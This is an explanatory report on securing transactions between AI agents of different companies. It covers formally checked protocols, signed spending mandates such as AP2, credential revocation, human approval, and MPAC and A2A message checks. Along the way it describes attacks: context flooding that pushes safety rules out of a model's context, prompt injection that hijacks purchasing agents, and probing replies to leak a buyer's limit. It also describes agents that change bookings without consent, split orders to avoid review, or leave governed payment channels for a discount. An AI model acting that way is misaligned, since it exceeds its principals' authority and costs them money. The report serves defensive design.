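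The first repair keeps the analyst running until each researcher has finished, and a second fixes a similar fault in the reviewer's steps. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding another fault. The server purchase could fail in the same way if the sales agent stopped after sending one invoice and the buyer then asked for a correction.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks, which cover 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty and involve three to seven agents each. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the protocols. Thirty passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 protocols for hard tasks passed the first check. No final check took more than a minute.

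All nine tasks in which agents shared resources but sent no messages passed on the first attempt. Messages therefore seem harder to handle than shared resources, and agents on a marketplace interact almost entirely through messages.

TLC checked that no deadlock occurs, that two agents never hold the same exclusive resource, and that no resource stays locked and no message stays unread at the end. It did not check liveness properties, such as whether every run eventually ends. Xia and colleagues argue that a reviewer may legitimately reject a paper repeatedly, so requiring every run to end would exclude valid behaviour. They also found that when TLC ran out of time on a hard task, the repair sometimes simplified the protocol until it no longer represented the task well.

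The checked steps then go into each agent's prompt. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any use of a channel, message label or resource outside the topology. It does not check whether the agents take their steps in the right order.

Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others. One gives the agents the same prompts and tools but does not check their actions against the topology. Another uses a mediator that handles every lock and message for the agents, which makes violations impossible. The third gives the agents only a shared chat room. The researchers ran all 48 tasks with two models and with zero, one or two injected faults, for 3,456 runs in total. The table shows the results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini.

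| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks (in which agents keep acting but make no progress), but its agents completed only about half as many runs as those with the monitor. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. The deadlocks that remained under the monitor came from agents that took their steps in the wrong order, and Xia and colleagues suggest preventing this by tracking which step each agent is on.

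With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor or the mediator and by 30 to 36 points under the other two arrangements. Protocol enforcement therefore seems to matter more for weaker models.

These arrangements differ in more than one respect, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of model checking. A smaller test of 270 runs on 15 tasks isolates it better, because every run used the monitor and the only difference was whether the protocol had passed TLC. Deadlocks and livelocks fell from 31.1% of runs with protocols that had failed TLC to 14.1% with verified ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

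### Offering only the permitted tools

An agent is less likely to skip a step if it cannot see the tool for the next one. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that defines an agent by a set of states and the tools it may use in each. For example, a refund agent starts with only a tool for verifying the customer's identity. Once verification succeeds, the library replaces that tool with one for proposing a refund, which a human must approve. If the model calls a tool that is not available in its current state, the library rejects the call before it has any effect.

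Developers often build a new agent by extending an old one and could accidentally add a shortcut. Concordat compares the new agent's possible runs with the original's. If the new agent can reach "refunded" without verification and approval, the library does not create it.

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. He told the simulated customers to refuse the first request for confirmation and tell the agent to get on with it. The benchmark's standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made no changes without a "yes".

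This zero follows from the design of the test, because the library unlocks the tools with the same keyword that the experiment counts as consent. The keyword check would also accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's failures are more informative. In the first series of runs with Haiku, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark still gave full marks for eight of them because the booking ended up as expected.

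Concordat also had little effect on task success. With Haiku, its agent passed 105 of 128 runs and the standard agent passed 112. With GPT-4.1, its agent passed 22 of 50 and the standard agent passed 20. Neither difference is statistically significant, though tests of this size could miss a modest drop in success.

The buyer's engineers could use the same technique, without the supplier's cooperation, to hide the order tool until the purchasing agent has an open quote and a manager's approval. But the library controls only the tools of the agent it runs, so the supplier's agent can still send whatever its own software allows.

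### When another company runs the other agent

In each of these experiments, one research team ran every agent. On the marketplace, the operator would probably write the shared protocol, which would give it some power over the outcome: it would decide whose value prevails when both sides set a term at once, and which party makes each decision. An operator that earns a fee on every sale has a reason to make orders easy to place and hard to withdraw. A formal protocol at least lets the buyer check what the rules allow before joining, using a tool such as Tango.

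The operator who writes a global workflow also sees everything in it, so including the buyer's internal approvals reveals which purchases need a manager's signature. An agent can keep such details private by taking part in several protocols at once, and Christie and colleagues show how to do this. The purchasing agent can ask a manager for approval under a private protocol, then use the answer to choose between Buy and Reject in the shared one, so that the supplier sees only the choice.

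A harder problem is that the proofs assume every participant runs its adapter or its projected program, and no company can inspect another's software. In the workflow with the courier, suppose the buyer's software tells the sales agent that it accepts the quote but tells the courier's agent that it declines. The courier's agent finishes at once, and the sales agent asks for a delivery that will never happen. The proof of deadlock freedom does not cover this case, because a projected program would always send both agents the same decision. The operator could detect the contradiction if both control messages passed through its systems. Sikaroudi notes that researchers have also developed monitors that enforce a session type on an untrusted participant.

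A monitor that blocks wrong messages still cannot make a silent party act. As Chopra and colleagues point out, a seller that has shipped goods and received no payment cannot tell whether the payment message is late or the buyer never sent it. Their Mandrake software lets the seller's agent send a daily reminder, up to five times. If the buyer still does not answer, a protocol could let the seller cancel the sale. The run would then end properly, but the seller would have neither the money nor the goods.

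Messages sent in the correct order can also be false. If the quote included a stock level, the sales agent could still enter a false figure, and the protocol would only stop it from giving the buyer a different figure later in the same purchase. This would help somewhat in a dispute, because both companies' records would contain the same false claim.

Honest agents can still misunderstand each other, as with the delivery date of 1 March. Chopra and colleagues recommend defining the meaning of messages as commitments, separately from the protocol. For example, an offer would commit the seller to supply the goods if the buyer accepts, and acceptance would commit the buyer to pay. One of their tools, Cupid, turns these definitions into database queries that a company could use to look up what each side still owes. But the purchase protocol would let the purchasing agent commit its company to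 $25,000 as easily as to $18,500, because none of the protocol's terms refers to the buyer's limit.

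## Limits on what an agent may commit its principal to

The simplest way to set a spending limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, but this is weak because a language model can misread an instruction or lose track of it in a long negotiation. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes an attack called context flooding, in which the attacker keeps up harmless conversation until the agent's safety rules fall outside the model's context window, then sends a malicious request. A sales agent that sends long messages could push out an instruction such as "spend at most $20,000" in the same way, even by accident.

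A credential is a digital statement of what an agent may do, signed with a secret key that only the issuer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who issued the credential and that nobody has altered it. Ordinary software makes this check, so the other agent can't change the limit through persuasion.

### From the grant to the order

The buyer's company issues its purchasing agent a credential that specifies what the agent may buy and from whom, a spending cap and an expiry time. The credential also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the credential cannot use it without the agent's secret key. The purchasing agent may pass part of its authority to a second agent by signing a narrower credential. When an order arrives, the supplier or a payment company checks every signature in the chain back to the buyer and compares the order with the limits in each credential.

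An order is authorized only if every grant in the chain permits it. If Aᵢ is the set of orders that grant i permits, the effective authority after n grants is the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. The lowest spending cap and the earliest expiry time in the chain therefore apply.

| Grant | Cap | Suppliers | Goods | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to purchasing agent | $20,000 | A, B, C | Servers, support contracts | Friday |
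| Purchasing agent to negotiating agent | $15,000 | B, C, D | Servers | Thursday |
| Negotiating agent to ordering agent | $18,000 | B, D | Servers, support contracts | Saturday |
| Effective authority | $15,000 | B | Servers | Thursday |

The ordering agent may spend up to $15,000 on servers from supplier B, although its own credential allows $18,000 and includes supplier D. If supplier D checked only that last credential, it would wrongly accept an $18,000 order.

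Permissions from separate chains add up instead of narrowing each other. The Decentralized Identity Foundation considers this useful because people often need to combine permissions from different sources in one request. But it also means a company can't lower an agent's limit just by issuing a smaller credential. An agent that holds one credential for $20,000 and another for $10,000 can present the larger one until the company cancels it.

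The intersection also limits only each order, not the total. If the purchasing agent authorizes two other agents to spend $15,000 each, both grants are below its own $20,000 limit, but together they allow $30,000 of spending. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total.

### Signed purchase mandates in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls AP2's credentials "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays and to whom. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. A person who is present can sign the closed mandates directly.

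If nobody will be present during the purchase, a manager at the buyer's company reviews the conditions on a screen that no language model controls and signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate could list acceptable servers and suppliers, and the payment mandate could set a maximum of $20,000. The purchasing agent then negotiates, and the supplier signs a checkout with a final price of $18,500.

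The agent signs two closed mandates that contain a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters this checkout. Whoever holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment mandates before releasing a payment token. The supplier checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

All these checks must run in ordinary, deterministic code. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked purchasing agent could still choose poor servers, but it could not pay $25,000 for them or pay a supplier outside the list.

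This arrangement also helps keep the cap secret from the supplier. The cap is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the supplier receives the checkout mandate. However, AP2 allows a supplier to act as its own payment processor. Such a supplier might see the cap after the agents have settled the price, and could then use it in the next negotiation.

AP2 is less strict about repeated orders. The agent's software must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping mandates. If the agent's software fails and nobody else intervenes, the agent could place two $18,500 orders under a $20,000 cap. AP2 defines a budget that counts earlier payments, but that budget is for mandates the agent may use repeatedly.

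A mandate also restricts only the terms encoded in it. AP2 defines constraints on merchants, items, amounts, payment methods and payment dates, so the purchasing agent could accept servers without a warranty and still meet all of them. Developers can define new constraints, but every party that checks a mandate then has to support them. AP2 version 0.2 also leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, so it does not specify the longer chain in the table above.

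### Proving who the other agent is

A supplier that receives an order also needs to know whose agent sent it, and a buyer that receives a quote needs to know the same. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard web encryption protects the connection but does not show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. It proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. In mutual attestation, the two agents prove their identities to each other before they deal.

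Under InterSAGE, permissions can be removed but not added between the developer and the running agent. If the developer's credential for the sales agent excludes taking payments, the supplier cannot add that permission by changing a setting. This protects the buyer from an impostor or an agent with unauthorised powers, but a genuine sales agent can still make a false offer.

Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper*, relies on a registry instead. Each network has one central service, called the Root. Registrars check agents and submit their records to the Root, and discovery services let other agents search the accepted records. A registrar or discovery service s has authority only if two conditions hold:

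Authorised(s) = Active(s) ∧ Valid(s)

The network's governance record must list the service as active, and the service must hold a valid credential from the Root. A suspended service therefore can't keep operating with an old credential. The drawback is that everyone depends on the Root. Xu acknowledges that participants could not tell cryptographically whether someone had stolen the Root's key, and that networks with different Roots cannot yet work together.

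*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) proposes permissions that weaken over time. A person's device signs the first mandate, and each later mandate is time-limited and no broader than its parent. Baur Software's *Hard questions, honest answers* describes access that decays from active to degraded, then read-only, then suspended, without anyone having to withdraw it. If the manager forgets about the purchasing agent, the agent might lose the power to place orders but still be able to read quotes.

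| Design | What the other side can check | How authority ends or narrows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | That a person or a trusted agent provider authorised this purchase | Signed conditions and an expiry time | Public specification and sample code; work on a standard under way |
| InterSAGE | Developer, code, operator and setting | Each stage can only remove permissions | Position paper; performance tests and deployment results deferred |
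| OpenAgenet | That the registry currently accepts the agent's record | Change of status in the registry | Technical specification and open-source project |
| Principal Agent Protocol | The chain of mandates back to a person | Expiry and stepwise decay | Early open-source version and an informational draft by one author |

AP2 is the closest to wide use, but its future form is undecided. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association for authentication standards, announced in April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent. Most companies already use the older technology internally, in identity and access management systems that record what each employee and program may do. Such a system was in place in the failure that Reid and colleagues describe, and it contained the correct limit.

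### A limit that changed during the negotiation

In the example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the company realises that it meant to authorise $10,000 and corrects the figure in its access management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

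The supplier's agent did nothing wrong and could not see the change. The buyer can use the marketplace's dispute process, but whether the contract binds the buyer is a legal question.

Several proposals account for changes in an agent's authority while it works. The draft specification *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) notes that an agent needs authorisation decisions in the middle of a task, long after the user started it. Another draft, *AIP* (2026), lets an issuer revoke a compromised agent immediately. But revocation can stop an order only if somebody rechecks the agent's status before accepting the order.

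### How long revoked authority stays usable

Suppose a credential has a lifetime L and the company revokes it at age a. If nobody checks its status again, it stays usable for the rest of its lifetime, L − a. Now suppose that the software which accepts orders checks the status at intervals of C, and that a change takes a delay d to reach the server that answers these checks. In the worst case, the software checks just before the server learns of the change and does not check again until C later. The longest time for which the revoked credential can stay usable is therefore

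W = min(L − a, C + d).

The table applies this to a three-day negotiation in which the company lowers the limit after 24 hours. It assumes that a change takes five minutes to reach the server.

| Design | Longest time the old limit stays usable |
|---|---|
| Credential for 72 hours, checked only at the start | 48 hours |
| Credential for 72 hours, status checked every hour | 65 minutes |
| Credential for one hour, renewed only at the current limit | 60 minutes |
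| Status checked for every order | 5 minutes, plus the time between check and order |
| One system stores the limit and signs each order | No gap |

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. Short lifetimes suit quick purchases better than long negotiations. If a manager had to sign a new open mandate every hour, the three-day negotiation would require 72 signatures. Software could renew the mandate automatically, but it would have to look up the current limit each time, which would amount to an hourly status check.

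A registry has the same delay if its users rely on stored copies. In OpenAgenet, discovery services can read changes in authorisation from a local cache, so they might still treat a suspended registrar as active until the cache updates.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal. This would have prevented the purchase in their example, but a hijacked or faulty agent could skip the step. A stronger safeguard is for the company to require its own signature on every order and tell the marketplace to reject orders without one. A signing service signs an order only if the order is within the current limit. The service handles orders and limit changes one at a time, so it never approves an order using a limit that the company has already replaced.

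This design also keeps the limit secret, because the supplier sees only a signature. However, the company cannot buy anything while the signing service is down. The service also cannot stop an order it has already signed, even if the manager notices a mistake a minute later. For such cases, Reid and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before a transaction clears, so that the buyer can still withdraw.

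### Human approval and its limits

All these checks assume the current limit is right. In the server example, the company made the original mistake itself, so even a perfect signing service would have approved a $19,000 order on the first day. A person who saw that order might have noticed the mistake.

Reid and colleagues advise companies to define which actions have serious consequences, such as purchases above a certain value, and to require human approval before the agent takes them. MPAC, the protocol for agents with several principals, also provides for approval before execution. In AP2, a seller that is unsure whether its offer meets the buyer's conditions can also return an error that brings a person back to confirm the purchase.

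An agent can avoid a limit on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones. If approval starts at $5,000, four orders of $4,600 total $18,400 without any review. An agent could do this innocently, for example because four small discounts save more than one large one. The threshold should therefore apply to the running total with each supplier. Price is also a poor guide to whether the company can undo a commitment. Sending a supplier confidential network plans costs nothing, but the company can't make them confidential again.

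The harder limit is human time. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes per order, or 80 orders in an eight-hour day. If the company's agents propose 400 orders a day, the backlog grows by 320 a day. The company can raise the threshold until only 80 orders need review, but if the other 320 average $2,000, its agents then spend $640,000 a day without review. Four more reviewers could handle all 400 orders, but the backlog would return if the agents proposed more.

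The reviewer could also spend less time on each order, but then approval soon becomes a formality. It seems better to have people review the conditions once, as with AP2's open mandates, and let software apply them to each order. People can then concentrate on orders that fall outside the conditions or that the company could not reverse. But the manager still has to foresee what might go wrong, and the manager who typed $20,000 instead of $10,000 would probably have signed the mandate too.

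Waiting periods give people more time, but the delay costs money. A supplier that must hold ten servers for two days while the buyer reconsiders can't sell them to anyone else, so it may ask for a higher price or prefer a buyer who commits at once.

### Bargaining away security requirements

An agent may also give up protections to get a deal. Suppose the sales agent offers $500 off if the buyer pays by direct bank transfer, outside the marketplace's payment system. An agent told to get the lowest price would count the $500 as a gain. If there is a 5% chance that the supplier takes an $18,500 payment and never delivers, the expected loss is $925, but the agent's task doesn't include weighing that loss against the discount.

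An experienced human buyer would probably refuse, or at least ask a colleague. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent does not automatically know its organisation's standards of conduct, and that AI systems are prone to misreading tasks with unstated assumptions. "Use the marketplace's payment system" may be one such assumption. Even if the company states the rule, the agent may weigh it against the instruction to save money.

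Agents can also negotiate the technical side of a deal. Zou and colleagues describe the Agent Network Protocol, which includes a layer where agents negotiate which protocol to use. This helps unfamiliar agents connect, but it could also let one agent propose a protocol without signed quotes. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that a counterparty may ask an agent to switch to a protocol the counterparty has chosen.

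The worry that agents would leave a governed channel for a better price is based more on reasoning than on observed deals. The Zenity Labs attack relied on hidden instructions, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would do this.

The remedy does not depend on how common the problem is. The company can enforce security requirements without relying on the agent, for example by letting it connect only to the marketplace. If the purchasing agent had no tool for bank transfers, it could discuss the offer but could not make the payment. Reid and colleagues also recommend treating any link or address from a counterparty as content to read rather than an instruction to follow. With these restrictions, the buyer will lose some cheap deals, including a few from honest suppliers who only wanted to avoid the marketplace's fee.

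## Checking each message against the protocol

A spending limit or a rule about quotes has no effect until software checks messages against it. On the marketplace, a checker can read every order the purchasing agent sends, compare it with the information it has about the sender and the deal, and pass it on or reject it. Most of this checking, called runtime detection, needs only ordinary code rather than a language model.

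### Seven checks on one order

Suppose the purchasing agent orders ten servers for $18,500. The order lists the sender, recipient, message ID, time, quote, quantity, price and delivery address, and the agent has signed it. The table lists seven checks for such an order. Each example in the last column would fail only the check in its row.

| Check | What the checker compares | An invalid order that only this check catches |
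|---|---|---|
| Registered sender | The sender with the list of current members | The buyer closed its marketplace account this morning, but its agent still orders under yesterday's quote |
| Intact signature | The signature with the message and the sender's public key | Someone on the network has changed the delivery address to their own warehouse |
| No replay | The message ID and time with recent messages | An attacker resends a genuine order for spare drives, under a standing quote that permits repeated orders |
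| Correct fields | The fields with the agreed schema | The order has no delivery address |
| Permitted in the current state | The order with the stage of the deal | The agent accepts a quote that it rejected an hour ago |
| Current information | The terms the order relies on with the latest terms | The quote is still open, but the supplier has moved delivery from 1 March to 15 March |
| Sufficient authority | The order with the principal's limits | The order is for $25,000 and the limit is $20,000 |

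The replay example needs a standing quote, because with a one-off quote the first order would close the deal and the state check would also reject the copy. Replay protection catches only exact copies, so it would miss a second order under a new ID.

The checker looks up the sender first because it needs the sender's public key to verify the signature. It should verify the signature before recording the message ID. Otherwise, an attacker who sees an order in transit could send a forgery with the same ID that arrives first, and the checker would reject the genuine order as a duplicate.

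The later checks depend on records that change while messages arrive. If two buyers each order the last ten servers at the same moment, a checker that examines both orders before recording either will accept both. The checker has to check and record each order in a single step.

Replay protection also requires memory, and a time limit keeps that memory small. MPAC, the protocol for agents with several principals, rejects any message whose ID has already been used or whose timestamp falls outside a set window. Qian and colleagues recommend a window of five minutes. The checker can delete older IDs because it would reject those messages for their timestamps anyway. MPAC also saves the recent IDs regularly, so that an attacker can't resend those messages after a restart. Yuan and colleagues describe another method, in which each message has a higher sequence number than the one before. The checker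 then needs to store only the latest number, but it may reject honest messages that arrive out of order.

### How MPAC handles a shared set of terms

MPAC combines most of these checks in one system. Every agent connects to a coordinator, a program that puts all changes to shared information in a single sequence. Suppose the purchasing agent and the sales agent use MPAC to edit a shared sheet with the quantity, price and delivery date. Five layers of rules apply to both agents.

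The session layer controls who takes part. An agent must first send a greeting that identifies it and requests its roles, and the coordinator rejects its other messages until it does. The coordinator grants only the roles that the session's policy permits, so the sales agent can't make itself the arbiter.

In the intent layer, agents declare their planned actions before taking them. The sales agent might declare that it will change the delivery date, while the purchasing agent declares that it will accept the current terms. Each declaration lists the resources the agent will use or change, and the coordinator checks the lists for overlaps. It can't detect an overlap that nobody declared. For example, a different processor may need a larger power supply, but the coordinator would not connect the two unless an agent listed both.

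The operation layer covers the changes themselves, each of which carries a hash of the affected resource before and after the change. If the sales agent has already moved the delivery date, the purchasing agent's acceptance contains the hash of the old sheet, so the coordinator rejects the acceptance as outdated. The purchasing agent then has to read the new terms and decide again.

If two plans conflict, the conflict layer records the parties, the type of conflict and its severity. Each agent replies by acknowledging, accepting or disputing the record. The governance layer then determines who can settle the conflict. At first, the owners of the conflicting plans or an arbiter can settle it. After an agent escalates it, only an arbiter or the party chosen to receive the escalation can. If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource and rejects any further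 changes to it.

Qian and colleagues tried this on a small web application with five files. One Claude agent chose to fix a security fault in two files, and another chose to remove duplicated code from those two files and a third. The coordinator reported the overlap. Both agents, asked separately, said the security fix should go first. The second agent then submitted changes based on the old versions of the files. The coordinator rejected the changes, and the agent redid its work on the new versions.

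Two of the seven checks remain incomplete in MPAC. Qian and colleagues list signature verification across organisations as a gap. For authority, MPAC checks roles in the session, such as who may settle a conflict, but not how much the buyer may spend.

The announcements also suit colleagues better than a buyer and a seller. A purchasing agent that declares a high-priority plan to buy ten servers by Friday tells the supplier that it is in a hurry. Qian and colleagues plan to let participants receive only messages about the resources they follow, but the supplier would follow its own servers and so still receive the announcement.

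### Approval before execution and notice after it

Every MPAC session uses one of two modes and cannot switch between them. In the pre-commit mode, an agent proposes a change, waits for the coordinator's authorisation, makes the change and then reports it. In the post-commit mode, the agent makes the change first and notifies the coordinator afterwards.

If the purchasing agent orders under terms that the supplier has just changed, a coordinator in pre-commit mode can refuse the proposal before the supplier ships anything. In post-commit mode, the coordinator may not discover the conflict until the servers have shipped, and the companies then have to arrange a return. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend pre-commit mode for work between organisations and consider post-commit mode suitable for teams that trust their agents to act independently.

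Waiting for approval is slower, and it doesn't by itself stop an agent that ignores the answer. The agent carries out the change itself, so it could pay $19,000 after receiving authorisation for $18,500, and the coordinator would depend on the agent's own report. The marketplace could prevent this with payment software that releases money only for the authorised order.

### MPAC's tests and benchmark

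Qian and colleagues wrote two versions of MPAC, one in Python and one in TypeScript, with 223 tests in total. In 66 adversarial tests, an agent tries to get round the rules, for example by sending a message without a greeting, claiming the role of arbiter, or trying to change a frozen resource while omitting the optional field that links the change to a plan. MPAC catches the last of these, which many systems would miss, because it compares the resource itself with the list of frozen ones.

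The researchers wrote these tests after five rounds of independent audits had found faults in earlier versions. The tests are good evidence that the software blocks those known attacks, but they can't show how often it would stop unforeseen ones. Qian and colleagues have not formally verified the protocol, and they suspect remaining faults are most likely where the rules for plans, changes and conflicts interact.

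The MPAC benchmark measures speed. Three Claude agents reviewed a proposed code change that affected three connected modules. In the baseline, they worked one after another with human mediation, and conflicts were found only after the work was done. With MPAC, the agents announced their plans first and worked in parallel.

| | Baseline | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 131.8 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
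| Agents' decision time, added together | 63.1 seconds | 57.1 seconds |
| Waiting and rework, added together | 68.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

Coordination overhead fell by 95%, and the task finished 4.8 times faster. But MPAC's agents still spent a combined 60 seconds or so on decisions and coordination. They finished in 27 seconds because they worked in parallel, which simpler arrangements would also allow. Comparing MPAC with another parallel system would show how much MPAC's rules contribute.

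The result also comes from a single run, as Qian and colleagues stress. More importantly for governance, the benchmark does not measure how many invalid messages the coordinator caught or how many valid ones it rejected. A coordinator that accepted every message might have finished just as quickly.

### What A2A validates

Qian and colleagues claim that A2A assumes one principal. They point to its division of roles, in which, as they read it, an orchestrator delegates tasks to other agents, receives all the results and settles any ambiguity.

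AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, instead describes A2A as intended for work across organisational boundaries. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes A2A as attractive for such work because agents can keep their internals private, but adds that this opacity makes it harder to verify an agent's work and assign liability. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* likewise states that its purpose is communication between independent, potentially opaque systems. However, while A2A 1.0 can connect two companies, it leaves most of the rules for their dealings to them.

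| Check | A2A 1.0 | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Registered sender | Receiver must authenticate every request | Greeting required first; credentials required except in open sessions |
| Intact signature | Encrypted connection, but no signature field in messages | Unfinished between organisations |
| No replay | Optional | Required except in open sessions |
| Correct fields | Receiver must validate input, but the content can be free text | A schema for each of 21 message types |
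| Permitted in the current state | No messages to unknown or finished tasks | Defined states for plans, changes and conflicts |
| Current information | No field for the version of the terms | Hash of the resource before the change |
| Sufficient authority | Left to the implementer | Roles within the session |

Task states in A2A are too general to show which stage a purchase has reached. The protocol rejects a message to a completed task, but a task can be in progress whether or not the sales agent has issued a quote. The marketplace therefore has to add the rule that an order requires a quote.

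It also has to make orders recognisable. AGNTCY points out that no field in an A2A message names the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the content. "Ten at that price, please" is a correctly formed message, but software can't compare it with a quote or a limit until something has identified it as an order.

AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the sender declares the operation in a separate field. The declaration can restrict the sender's permissions but not expand them. If the purchasing agent declares a request for information but writes "we'll take them", the supplier's software should not treat the message as an order. Nobody has registered this extension, so it remains an illustration.

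Extensions can also cause a sales agent to miss a buyer's condition. Under the specification, an agent should ignore fields it does not recognise and carry on without an extension it does not support, unless its own card marks that extension as required. This lets old and new software work together. However, if the purchasing agent uses an extension field to say that the order is void if delivery is after 1 March, a sales agent that does not support the extension would process the order as unconditional. The purchasing agent should therefore read the supplier's card first and put the condition in the main text if the card does not list the extension.

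A2A 1.0 also lets suppliers sign their cards. A signature can reveal a forged card, but as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains, the buyer still needs to decide which signers to trust. The signature doesn't cover the messages that follow.

The protocol lets an agent pause a task when it needs authorisation, and the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. The working draft that AGNTCY quotes leaves the scope, duration and revocation of the resulting permission to implementers, credential issuers or extensions. It also forbids agents to assume that a permission covers later messages in the same task. If a manager approves an order for $18,500 and the sales agent then adds $600 for delivery, the purchasing agent may need to ask again.

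### Where the checker runs

Someone has to run these checks, and each possible place gives the checker different information and requires trust from different people.

| Place | Who must trust it | What it sees | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The sender's principal | The sender's limits, approvals and messages | Invalid orders leave the company, or no orders do |
| Receiver | The receiver's principal | Incoming messages and the receiver's own records | Invalid orders reach the sales agent, or sales stop |
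| Relay | Both principals | Messages that pass through it, but not necessarily the state of the deal | Messages wait, and the sender tries again |
| Shared coordinator | Every participant | All messages in the session and the shared records | Nobody can safely change the shared records |

The buyer's checker can enforce the spending limit in private, but the supplier has no reason to trust an unsigned statement that the order passed. The supplier's checker can compare an order with the current quote and stock, but the supplier gains little by rejecting a profitable order that exceeds the buyer's limit.

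A relay can check messages with little information about the purchase. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a relay modelled on email. Each company runs a server, and agents have addresses such as purchasing@buyer.example. The buyer's server authenticates the purchasing agent, signs the whole message and finds the supplier's server through the internet's domain name system. The supplier's server verifies and stores the message before confirming receipt. Until then, the buyer's server is responsible for delivery and keeps trying.

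This arrangement works even when the receiving agent is offline. In a test with agents from three domains, agents went offline or were replaced by new instances in ten runs, and all ten still ended with a hotel booking. The signature also stays with the message, so the supplier can check later which company sent it and whether anyone has altered it, as long as the public key remains available and trusted.

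The two companies must still trust both server operators, who hold the signing keys and can read the messages. Confirmation of receipt doesn't mean an order is valid. If an order waits six hours in an inbox, the quote may have expired, so the sales agent has to check the state again when it reads the message.

Qiu and colleagues found that the relay added a median delay of about 2.7 milliseconds compared with a direct connection. They ran everything on one machine with an in-memory file system, so delays between real companies would be longer. Even so, a relay is unlikely to add much time to a negotiation in which a language model takes several seconds to write each reply.

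A shared coordinator can catch contradictions that no single participant sees, such as a buyer telling the supplier yes and the courier no. MPAC assumes the coordinator is honest and can fail only by stopping. But a coordinator with a financial interest in the sale, such as a marketplace operator, might delay a withdrawal until the order has gone through.

When MPAC's coordinator stops, agents may continue to read and plan but must not change shared information. After a restart, the coordinator rebuilds its records from a saved copy and a log. If an agent made changes during the outage, the coordinator reports the difference and lets the participants settle it, because merging the records automatically could hide who changed what. Blocking all changes is sensible for new orders, but it also blocks cancellations. If the withdrawal deadline falls during the outage, a buyer who notices a mistake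 will miss it unless the marketplace accepts cancellations through another channel.

It therefore makes sense to split the checks for the server purchase. The buyer can enforce its limit, the marketplace can check identity, replay and the state of the deal, and the supplier can compare the order with its stock. But any of the three can then block a valid order.

### When rejection causes harm

Even low error rates add up over a negotiation. Suppose each of the seven checks wrongly rejects one valid message in 200, and the errors are independent. An honest negotiation of 20 messages involves 140 checks, so the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰, or about 50%.

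Real errors often come in clusters. If the buyer's clock is six minutes slow, a checker with a five-minute window rejects every order the buyer sends. A new protocol version can also cause many errors at once. A2A treats a message without a version number as version 0.3, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* describes how version 1.0 renamed one task state from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The JavaScript library for the new version became generally available four months after the specification was final. The libraries have a compatibility mode, but without it, a company's honest messages could suddenly look malformed.

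The checker's response can make such an error better or worse. If it discards a message silently, the sender can't tell a rejection from a lost connection and may keep resending. An error message prevents this but can mislead the sender. Suppose the marketplace accepts an order but the confirmation gets lost, so the purchasing agent resends the order with the same ID. If the marketplace answers only that the message is a duplicate, the agent may treat the order as failed and place a new one under a new ID. Repeating the original confirmation is safer.

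The A2A specification advises receivers to explain which field failed and how to correct it. This helps honest agents, but for some checks the explanation reveals confidential information. Suppose the buyer's software answers "over limit" when an offer exceeds the buyer's spending limit and "declined" when the purchasing agent wants a better price. A supplier who knows the limit is between $15,000 and $25,000 can offer $20,000, see which answer comes back, and repeat this with the half that contains the limit. Seven offers narrow the limit to a range of less than $100. The buyer can prevent this by giving the same answer in both cases. A2A has a similar rule that receivers should not let a client distinguish a task that does not exist from one it isn't allowed to see.

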